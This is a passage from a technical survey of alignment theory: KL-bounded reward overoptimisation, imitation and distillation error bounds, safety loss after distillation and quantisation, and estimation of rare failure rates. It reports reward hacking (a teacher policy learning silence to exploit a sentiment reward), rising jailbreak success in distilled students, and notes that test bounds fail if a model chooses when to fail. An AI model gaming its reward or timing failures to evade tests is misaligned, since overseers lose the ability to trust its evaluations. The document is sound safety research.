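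Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove finite limits for a family of heavy tails using Rényi divergences, which include the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, using these divergences kept the true reward closer to the score than using KL did. They also prove a finite limit for Best-of-N under such tails. In the example where the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, choosing the response with the largest error out of 1,000 gives an average error of 13.5. Its KL divergence is at most 5.9 nats, but other policies within that KL limit can have an arbitrarily large average error.

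### Reward curves in the square root of KL

Before these theorems, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from the base policy. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised policies against these, and tracked the gold reward. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed

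- d(α − βd) for Best-of-N,
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for Best-of-N. The gold reward then peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to the base policy's level at 25 nats. They chose the Best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than Best-of-N for the same gain, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can exploit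 a flawed reward but doesn't correct the reward. It adds that some recent large-scale training runs succeeded without an explicit KL penalty.

The Donsker–Varadhan bound explains the rising part of the curves. If the gold reward has Gaussian-like tails under the base policy, no method can raise it by more than σ√(2K). The decline needs another explanation because independent, normally distributed errors would never make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails, suspect that the error depends on utility.

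*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to the theory. If true rewards are independent and normal, they prove that a policy trained on M comparisons can gain at most

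σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger KL budget does not raise this limit. With p = 1, increasing the data from 1,000 to a million comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only 38%.

They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so this result alone is weak evidence for √(ln M) over ln M. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger reward models.

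### Limits relative to a learned imitator

A developer who wants a system to behave like a trusted person usually has only a base policy trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy that stays close to the imitator may not stay close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in 10,000. This error adds only 0.0001 nats to the forward KL(person‖imitator), which training on log loss reduces. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats from the imitator, which is within a limit of 10, but its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

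A careful imitator reasonably gives such actions some probability. In a situation unlike any in its training data, the data don't show what the person would do, so the imitator spreads its probability over many possible actions. Optimisation can then select the one with the highest reward.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the person, favouring shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be changed so that the person starts maximising the reward once some unprecedented event occurs. Both versions fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the change adds b bits to the program, the new version has at least 2^(−b) times the weight of the old one. The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−b) to reward-maximising behaviour after the event, and a policy that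 switches to this behaviour has a KL divergence of at most b × ln 2 nats from the imitator.

If b were 20, the KL divergence would be at most 14 nats over the system's remaining lifetime, however long that is. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

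#### An experiment with a silent teacher

The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The trained policy played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With total KL divergence limited to 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

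With a KL budget of 10 nats, the teacher learned a weaker version of the same behaviour. GPT-3.5 chose the base policy's conversations over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time, and over the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often, despite a lower average KL per token. An overseer should therefore check a conversation's total KL as well as its average per token.

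The experiment supports the claim that optimisation can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test the theorem directly, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence was not a sophisticated plan to maximise reward.

#### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose using a different base policy, the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models of the person assigns. If the true model is one of them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a policy that stays within the KL budget for the imitator also stays within it for the person. If the person would never take an action, no policy with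 a finite budget can take it.

However, the more the plausible models disagree, the more often the system has to ask a person for help or refuse to act. In an extreme case, it has no available action. Requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, or reliably approximate one, for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest a group of separately trained models as a possible first step. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses about the person.

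## From token-level log loss to whole responses in distillation

In distillation, the developer can read the teacher model's probability for every possible next token, which isn't possible when the teacher is a person, as in the previous section. Training compares the teacher and student models one token at a time, but an overseer wants to know how often whole responses go wrong. Small differences per token can add up over a long response.

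### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (the prefix). Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log ratio between teacher and student for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over the teacher's responses gives the chain rule:

KL(teacher‖student) = sum over positions of the average KL between next-token distributions,

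where the average is over prefixes that the teacher writes.

If the forward KL averages 0.001 nats per token, it totals 1 nat over a 1,000-token response. By the two-outcome bound, the student may then have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63 of producing an output that the teacher never produces. The student reaches this limit if, at every token, it has about a 0.001 chance of switching to such an output and otherwise matches the teacher. Whatever it writes after switching adds nothing to the forward KL, because the teacher never writes those prefixes.

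A 1,000-token response can average at most 0.00002 nats per token if it is to stay within the 0.02 nats of the earlier file-deletion example. For an agent that writes 100,000 tokens, the limit is 0.0000002 nats per token.

An overseer should add up the KL over all tokens before converting it to total variation. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the total of 1 nat gives an upper bound of 0.71 on the total variation. Applying it to each token separately gives a bound of 0.022 per token, which adds up to 22 over 1,000 tokens and is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1.

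### Do errors compound?

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that when a system acts step by step, each prediction changes its later inputs, so one mistake can lead to situations unlike anything in the training data.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard calculation. Suppose an imitator departs from a deterministic expert with probability ε at each of H steps, and after the first mistake it loses one point at every remaining step. When εH is small, the expected loss is about εH²/2. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the imitator loses 4.9 points on average, compared with 0.1 if it lost only one point per mistake. With H = 1,000, it loses 368 of the 1,000 available points on average.

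Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy, DAgger, in which the imitator acts and the expert shows what it would have done in the situations that arise. The loss then grows only linearly with H if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss. However, the expert must be available throughout training.

#### Log loss on whole responses

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that in the realizable case, ordinary log loss on the expert's data avoids much of the problem. The log losses of a response's tokens add up to the log loss of the whole response, so training picks the model under which the n complete training responses are most likely.

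A short argument limits how far this model can be from the teacher. Let P be the teacher's distribution over whole responses, Q a candidate student's, and h² the squared Hellinger distance between them. Expanding the square in the definition of h² shows that the average of √(Q/P) under P is 1 − h²/2. Training prefers Q to P only if the product of Q/P over the n responses is at least 1, and the product of √(Q/P) is then at least 1 too. That second product has an average of (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²/2). A quantity that is never negative reaches 1 with a probability no greater than its average. If the class contains N models, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen student satisfies

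h² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n.

The bound does not depend on the number of tokens in each response. With a million models, 10,000 responses and δ = 0.01, it is 0.0037 whether the responses have ten tokens or 10,000.

The response length H can still have an effect through N. If the student had separate parameters for each position, ln N would grow in proportion to H, and the older quadratic growth would be unavoidable. Transformers, however, use the same parameters at every position.

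The formula is of little use for calculating a real student's guarantee. For a student with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln N is about 11 billion, so the bound is informative only with more than 11 billion training responses. But in distillation an overseer can estimate h² directly from the average of √(Q/P) over responses sampled from the teacher. With n responses, the standard error is at most 2√(h²/n), which is 0.002 for an h² of 0.01 and 10,000 responses.

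### From Hellinger distance to regret

Suppose the teacher is deterministic, as when it always picks its most likely token. If the student gives a different response with probability q, then h² = 2 − 2√(1 − q), which is at least q. When the total reward of a response lies between 0 and R, the regret is at most Rq, so

policy regret ≤ R × h².

This conversion is linear. Foster and colleagues prove it, with 4R in place of R, for an agent in any environment, including one that reacts randomly to the agent's actions. They count whole runs that contain at least one disagreement. Until the first disagreement, the teacher and the student follow the same path, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. The older analysis multiplied the average error per step on the teacher's path by H.

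If every step can earn up to one point, R equals H and the regret grows linearly with length. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this, even one that queries the expert during training.

With a stochastic teacher, the regret can again scale with the square root of h². Suppose the teacher gives response A, worth 1, and response B, worth 0, equally often, and the student gives A 45% of the time. Then h² is 0.0025 and the regret is its square root, 0.05. If the teacher always gave A and the student gave it 95% of the time, the regret would still be 0.05, but h² would be 0.051.

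For any teacher, the bound of Foster and colleagues is

policy regret ≤ √(6σ² × h²) + a term proportional to R × h², up to logarithms.

Here σ² measures how much the teacher's random choices change the expected reward, and it never exceeds the variance of the teacher's total reward. They prove that the dependence on σ² is unavoidable in general. But if a teacher varies only its wording and every wording is equally good, σ² is zero and the bound is again linear up to a logarithmic factor.

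This helps with events that the teacher never causes. If the reward is 1 when a response avoids the event and 0 otherwise, the teacher always gets 1, however much its responses vary, and the student causes the event with probability at most h².

In experiments with a simulated walking robot, the regret for a given number of demonstrations was the same at every horizon. In the Atari game BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew. In simplified experiments on text generation with transformers, regret also depended little on length, though the results were less clear.

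### When the student cannot match the teacher

A student much smaller than its teacher usually can't reproduce it exactly, so the problem is misspecified. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure the consequences with an approximation factor. When there is enough data to make sampling error negligible, this factor is the trained student's squared Hellinger distance from the teacher, divided by the smallest such squared distance that any student in the class could reach.

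They prove that the factor for log loss can grow in proportion to H, even when every model in the class gives every token a reasonable probability. If some models give tokens almost no probability, the factor can be infinite. They bound the factor above by about H ln W, where W is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to a student's. With H = 1,000 and W = 100, this is about 4,600, ignoring constants. Even if the class contained a student with an h² of 0.0001, the bound for the trained student would be 0.46.

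#### A rare context that spoils the common one

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. Every response has H tokens, each 0 or 1. The teacher tosses a fair coin for each token in a common context, but always outputs 1 in a rare context, which has probability 1/H.

The student has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, which it uses in both contexts. Its probability of writing a 1 is the logistic function of θ in the rare context and of θ/√H in the common one. At θ = 0, the student writes a 1 with probability 1/2 in both contexts, which matches the teacher perfectly in the common context but not in the rare one. Raising θ improves the match in the rare context but worsens it in the common one.

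For H = 1,000, the two extremes compare as follows.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess log loss from the common context (nats) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Excess log loss from the rare context (nats) | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Total excess log loss (nats) | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Log loss is lowest at θ = 1, although the squared Hellinger distance there is about 32 times as large. The rare context occurs once in 1,000 prompts, where a coin-tossing student has an excess loss of 693 nats over the 1,000 tokens. The squared Hellinger distance within one context can't exceed 2, so the rare context adds at most 0.002 to the total distance.

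At θ = 1, each token in the common context is a 1 with probability 0.508 instead of 0.5. That adds only 0.000125 nats per token, but the difference is noticeable over a whole response. The teacher produces 504 or more 1s in 41% of these responses, and the student in 61%. More data would not help, because θ = 1 minimises the true expected loss. At H = 10,000, the ratio between the two squared Hellinger distances is about 310.

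#### Can better training avoid the amplification?

Rohatgi and colleagues show that a constant factor is possible in principle. Their method compares every candidate student with every rival on whole responses and limits how much any one response can count, so a rare context cannot dominate. This requires optimising over pairs of models, which is impractical for large model classes.

They also propose changing log loss for distillation by mixing a small share of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. A token to which the student gives almost no probability then no longer produces an unlimited loss, and the factor no longer depends on W. The factor still grows with H, and they prove that, in the worst case, this is true of any method that fits the model one position at a time. In the case they construct to prove this, the smallest achievable error is 2^(−H),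 so a factor of 1,000 would make no practical difference there.

Jiang and colleagues found an efficient method whose factor is at most proportional to √H when there are two possible tokens and the class uses a linear function of known features to set each token's probability. The method gives less weight to the few training responses that would pull the parameters away from a good fit to the rest, and adds back a small multiple of the ordinary gradient to keep training stable. If the multiple is too small, it is hard to correct for the exceptional responses, and if it is too large, the factor of H returns. The two effects are equal when the multiple is 1/√H.

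They also prove, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised solution, that no efficient method that must return a model from the class can do better for every number of parameters. For H = 1,000, √H is about 32, so if the best student in the class has an h² of 0.001, the trained student's h² is guaranteed to be at most about 0.032, ignoring constants. A factor of H would give a bound of 1. In many cases the new method does much better than √H, because the factor applies only to responses that the best student makes less than half as likely as the teacher does. In the example with two contexts, the new method's error stays proportional to 1/H.

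Jiang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method could beat √H by returning a model from outside the class. These theorems also do not cover transformers, whose features change during training.

### Forward KL on teacher outputs, reverse KL on student outputs

By the chain rule, reverse KL at each token, averaged over prefixes that the student writes, also adds up to the reverse KL of whole responses. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that developers can combine either direction of KL with either source of prefixes, but only forward KL on the teacher's prefixes and reverse KL on the student's add up in this way. For a mixed pair, such as forward KL on the student's prefixes, an overseer could still convert each token's KL to a total variation and sum the results. At 0.001 nats per token, the sum is again 22, which is useless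 as a bound.

As in the file-deletion example, reverse KL gives a tighter limit on rare events. If the KL between teacher and student is 1 nat over a whole response, and the teacher causes some event once in a million responses, the student may cause it with probability up to 0.63 under forward KL and up to 0.095 under reverse KL.

*An RL View of OPD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites distillation on the student's outputs as maximising a reward with a KL penalty. The reward for each token is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to a reference model's, and η is 1, which makes the teacher the optimal policy. By the identity for penalised objectives in an earlier section, the student's shortfall on this objective is exactly its reverse KL from the teacher, with no square root.

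Training doesn't quite minimise this quantity. The usual update treats the student's prefixes as fixed, so it leaves out how changing the student changes those prefixes. An overseer can still measure the finished student's reverse KL, as long as the estimate uses fresh student outputs and sums over each response rather than averaging per token.

#### Experiments on the choice of divergence

Piskorz and colleagues trained small Llama and Qwen students on three reasoning tasks, separately varying the direction of KL, the source of the prefixes and the learning rate. With Llama, average accuracy was between 71% and 73% in every setting under forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% under reverse KL, depending heavily on the learning rate. Training on the student's own outputs gave no consistent advantage in accuracy, but it improved results on harder versions of an arithmetic task. Forward KL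 led to larger gains when the student had many tries at a problem, as one would expect from a loss that penalises giving the teacher's answers too little probability.

A low average KL can hide a gap at a few tokens. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) trained students on their own outputs with reverse KL. When the teacher had a skill that the students lacked, the KL fell towards zero and more than 95% of the students' outputs became exactly right. When the teacher knew facts that the students didn't, the KL levelled off above zero and no student got more than about 30% of outputs right. The remaining KL was concentrated at the tokens that depended on a missing fact.

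#### Prefixes that neither model would write

A loss on fixed responses measures a model only at the prefixes in those responses. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that, if a model's behaviour at different prefixes can vary independently, two models can have the same training loss even though one always returns to refusing after an unsafe opening and the other never does. When the models write their responses from the beginning, their refusal rates differ by at most the probability of reaching that opening. This bound no longer applies if a user can supply the start of the response. Real networks share parameters between prefixes, so their behaviour does not vary independently, but the loss alone still doesn't determine what they do at prefixes outside the fixed responses.

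### Losses on the teacher's top tokens

The chain rule requires the KL over the whole vocabulary, which in current models has 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. To save storage, developers often keep only the teacher's k most likely tokens at each position. They rescale the teacher's and the student's probabilities for these tokens so that each set sums to one, then minimise the KL between the two rescaled distributions. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published values of k from 10 to 128.

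Let m be the teacher's total probability for the other tokens, the tail, and let m′ be the student's. The full KL at a position splits into three parts:

full KL = kl(m, m′) + (1 − m) × (KL among the top tokens) + m × (KL within the tail).

The truncated loss contains only the KL among the top k tokens. In an example from Khanbayov and Kurban with 12 tokens and k = 4, the teacher has a tail probability of 0.20 and the student 0.60, but both divide the rest among the top four tokens in the same proportions. The truncated loss is therefore zero, while the full KL is 0.335 nats. Over a 1,000-token response, a gap of this size at every position would add up to 335 nats.

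Adding the same amount to the student's scores for all the top tokens changes its tail probability but not the truncated loss. The gradient in that direction is zero, so the loss doesn't correct a tail that has drifted. Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B with k = 256. Over 500 training steps, the average gap between the teacher's and student's tail probabilities grew from 0.028 to 0.057. With the full KL, it fell slightly, to 0.026. Adding ordinary log loss on the training text reduced the gap to about a quarter of its size but did not remove it.

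The effect on performance can be small. Khanbayov and Kurban found that it mattered less than the choice of teacher and student. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reported the same validation loss with k = 128 as with the full distribution when training also included log loss on the data. Equal validation loss is evidence of similar average quality but doesn't show how the student distributes its tail probability.

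#### Alternatives to plain truncation

Akhondzadeh and colleagues combine all the tail tokens into one bucket. Their loss is a reverse KL, so the bucket adds the term kl(m′, m), and the student's tail probability has to match the teacher's. The loss still omits the KL within the tail. In the Llama experiment, the teacher's tail probability was about 0.02, and without increasing the loss, a student could put all of it on a single token that the teacher almost never uses.

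*Let the Data Decide* (2026) truncates the teacher but keeps the student's probabilities for the full vocabulary. The loss then equals the KL among the top tokens plus −ln(1 − m′), where m′ is the student's tail probability, so a small loss does limit m′. But the loss is lowest when m′ is zero, so training pushes the student away from the teacher's actual distribution and towards never using rare tokens.

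*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) stores randomly sampled tokens instead of the most probable ones and reweights them so that the gradient is correct on average. This method preserved the performance of full distillation in models of up to 3 billion parameters while storing 0.01% of the teacher's outputs.

Developers can also store the internal vector from which the teacher computes its token scores. For Qwen3-8B, this vector takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the scores. Anyone with the teacher's output layer can recover the full distribution from the vector. Khanbayov and Kurban show that top-k probabilities determine that distribution only if k is greater than the length of the vector, here 4,096. The published values of k they found were 14 to 500 times too small.

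An overseer who can run both models doesn't need stored data, because they can compute the full KL from both models' distributions on a sample of test prompts, however the developer trained the student.

### Safety after distillation and compression

Even the full KL is an average over prompts, so a small value allows large changes on a few of them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and the teacher refuses 90% of these while the student refuses 22%. By the two-outcome formula, this requires a KL of about 1.06 nats on each harmful prompt, which adds about 0.0001 nats to the overall average.

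Distillation data often contain no harmful prompts. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used 15,000 harmless instructions to distill three safety-trained students from larger models of the same families. The students got better at following instructions, but when training used the models' standard chat format, they also complied with more harmful requests. Llama's compliance rate rose from 12% to 40% on one benchmark, and Gemma's rose from 16% to 51% on another. Training on plain text without the chat markers usually raised compliance less. On the same benchmarks, Gemma's rate then rose to 19%, though Llama's still rose to 30%.

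A student model can become less safe when trained on a safer teacher's responses. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) fine-tuned three open models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them more resistant to jailbreaks. Jailbreak attempts succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time. After fine-tuning, the success rate against the students rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B.

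The learning rate can also change a student in ways that its accuracy on the task does not measure. When Piskorz and colleagues trained students with forward KL, task accuracy was similar at both learning rates. But average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

Unwanted traits can pass from teacher to student too. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes earlier work in which students picked up a modified teacher's traits from training data unrelated to those traits. It notes that evaluations of distilled models usually check only whether the student kept the teacher's abilities.

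#### Quantised models

Developers also compress models by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and storage format for both answer quality and refusal of harmful requests. In nine of them, quality fell by less than two percentage points or improved, while refusals fell by at least ten. The table shows five of these, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares a model's answers with reference answers. AWQ and GPTQ are two common methods for storing parameters in four bits.

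| Model and method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −21 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12 |

Seven of the 11 models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ were in this group. A developer who ran safety tests only on models that had lost more than two points of quality would have approved all seven. Kadadekar also compared three quality measures with several safety measures across the compression levels of each model. For every pair of measures, better quality went with better safety in some models and with worse safety in others, so no fixed correction could turn a quality score into a safety estimate.

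Log loss has similar limits as a test of compression. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. Perplexity on general text ranked the compression methods correctly for financial classification tasks, but not for questions that required calculation. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but gave worse answers to those questions.

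Compression does not always reduce safety. None of Kadadekar's 16 cases with five or more bits per parameter fell into the dangerous group, and their refusal rates changed by less than three points. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier findings that compression can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, and that four-bit storage sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness. Kadadekar tested no models larger than about 7 billion parameters and used other language models to judge the responses. However, a second judge agreed with the first on 90% of the items it checked and confirmed all the dangerous cases.

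## From average error to rare catastrophic failures

A bound on average loss limits the total harm a system does, but not how that harm is spread across cases. An overseer who can accept many small mistakes but not a single catastrophe needs to know about the worst cases.

### What an average allows

If a system's loss is never negative and averages ε, its average loss on the worst fraction α of cases is at most ε/α. It reaches this limit when every other case has zero loss. For example, if loss ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.001, the average loss can be as high as 0.1 on the worst 1% of cases and 1, which is complete failure, on the worst 0.1%.

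A failure rate of 0.1% over ten million queries means 10,000 failures. If each failure has a loss of 1, the average loss is the same as for a system with a loss of 0.001 on every query, such as slightly clumsy wording. Any transfer function gives both systems the same bound, because it uses only the average loss, which doesn't show where the errors fall. If the mean loss is ε, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases can be as high as ε/α. This bound is already linear in ε, so the square root doesn't cause the problem. To guarantee an average loss below 0.1 in the worst one-in-a-million cases, an overseer would need a mean loss below 0.0000001.

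Knowing how much the loss varies helps. Looking only at the worst fraction α makes those cases 1/α times as likely, which is a change of distribution with a chi-squared divergence of 1/α − 1. The earlier chi-squared limit on the average error therefore gives

average loss in the worst fraction α ≤ ε + (standard deviation of the loss) × √(1/α − 1).

With a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.002, the worst 0.1% of cases average at most 0.064 instead of 1. As before, a sample without catastrophes would underestimate the standard deviation.

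### Classifiers when harm is rare

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 99.99% of the time but catches no harmful requests. Similarly, a model that gives every request a 0.0001 probability of being harmful has a log loss of only 0.0010 nats.

Another classifier might catch 99% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and block 9,999 harmless ones. Its accuracy would be 99.0%, lower than the accuracy of the classifier that does nothing. Only about 1% of the requests it blocked would be harmful.

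The bounds on excess classification error require extremely small losses here. Suppose the best possible classifier makes no mistakes, and an overseer wants to show that the actual one catches at least 90% of harmful requests. Its error must be at most 0.00001, and the square-root bound guarantees this only if the excess log loss is below 0.00000000005 nats. Each missed request adds at least ln 2 to the total loss, which gives a linear bound that requires a log loss below about 0.000007 nats. This is still 150 times lower than the loss of the model that treats all requests alike.

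Weighting the mistakes by their cost does not remove the difficulty. If missing a harmful request costs c times as much as blocking a harmless one, the system should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(c + 1). The derivation for equal costs then gives

excess cost ≤ (c + 1) × √(excess squared error).

With c = 1,000, allowing every request gives an average loss of 0.1 per request. The bound falls below 0.1 only when the excess squared error is below 0.00000001.

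Overseers can instead separately measure the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests blocked. But a random sample of 100,000 requests contains only about ten harmful ones. Even if the classifier catches all ten, overseers can say with 95% confidence only that it misses at most 26% of harmful requests. Deliberately collecting harmful requests gives a larger sample, but the measured miss rate then applies only to requests like those collected.

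The same arithmetic affects tests of a model's own behaviour, because developers usually use another model to judge the responses. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a model that fails once in 10,000 responses will appear to fail 11 times as often.

### What failure-free tests can show

If a system fails with probability p, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability is 5% when pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. An overseer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The limit is about 3.7/n if the overseer uses a two-sided interval, as Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) do in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. One failure in the n tests raises the one-sided limit to about 4.7/n.

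A system that fails once in ten million queries will fail once, on average, in a deployment of that size. Ruling out a higher failure rate takes 30 million failure-free tests, three times the number of queries in the deployment.

The 3/n rule also applies only to the distribution of queries in the tests. If deployment makes some queries up to 100 times as likely, the limit rises to 300/n. No such limit applies if attackers choose the queries or if the model chooses when to fail. Testing many systems also weakens the evidence. A system with a failure rate of 3/n passes 5% of the time, so a developer who tests 20 such systems has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

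### Estimating the tail directly

The 3/n rule assumes nothing about how a system works. Some methods use extra information, such as a model's token probabilities or internal activations, to estimate much lower failure rates with the same number of tests. Most of these methods don't guarantee a limit on the error in their estimates.

#### Sampling from an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing one response per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to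 17.9%.

They used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with fewer samples. This method draws responses from an altered model that fails often, and weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Averaging these weights over all responses, with harmless ones counted as zero, gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate.

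For example, suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 responses, and the altered model makes every harmful response 5,000 times as likely, so it fails half the time. Each harmful response then has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, which gives an estimate of 0.0001 with a standard error of about 4.5% of that estimate. The same number of samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

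Angell and colleagues made the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations. The vector is the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples. To keep the altered model similar to the original, they could mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after a few tokens. They chose these settings by estimating the forward KL from the original model's harmful responses to the altered model.

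On most requests, 1,000 samples from the altered model gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The check is weakest for the rarest failures, because the original model's samples may not contain any. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain none.

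The method can also miss harmful responses that the altered model almost never produces. If these make up half of the original model's harmful responses, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and the sample won't reveal the problem. Each estimate also applies only to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

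#### Searching over prompts

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that depend on the prompt. They estimated how often a random prompt would lead a transformer to output a particular token. The transformers had one, two or four layers and always output their most likely next token. The prompts came from eight simple distributions, such as strings of random English words. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts to get nearly exact probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

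The two importance sampling methods make prompts that lead to the target token more common in the sample. One adjusts the probability of each prompt token separately, according to its average effect on the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours high scores. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, probably because tokens interact more in larger models.

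Both methods have to find prompts that cause the event. Finding them can be impossible even when the event's probability is easy to calculate. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns each input into a code that looks random. Nobody can find an input that produces a given code, but the probability that a random input produces it is about one divided by the number of possible codes.

#### Extrapolating from internal activations

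Wu and Hilton's alternative works without a prompt that makes the model fail. It runs the model on ordinary prompts and records the vector from which the model computes its token scores. It then splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 prompts, this gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token.

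This activation extrapolation was more accurate than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling. A simpler version, which fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a measured property of whole responses had a strongly non-normal distribution, which made rare outcomes more likely than a normal distribution would predict.

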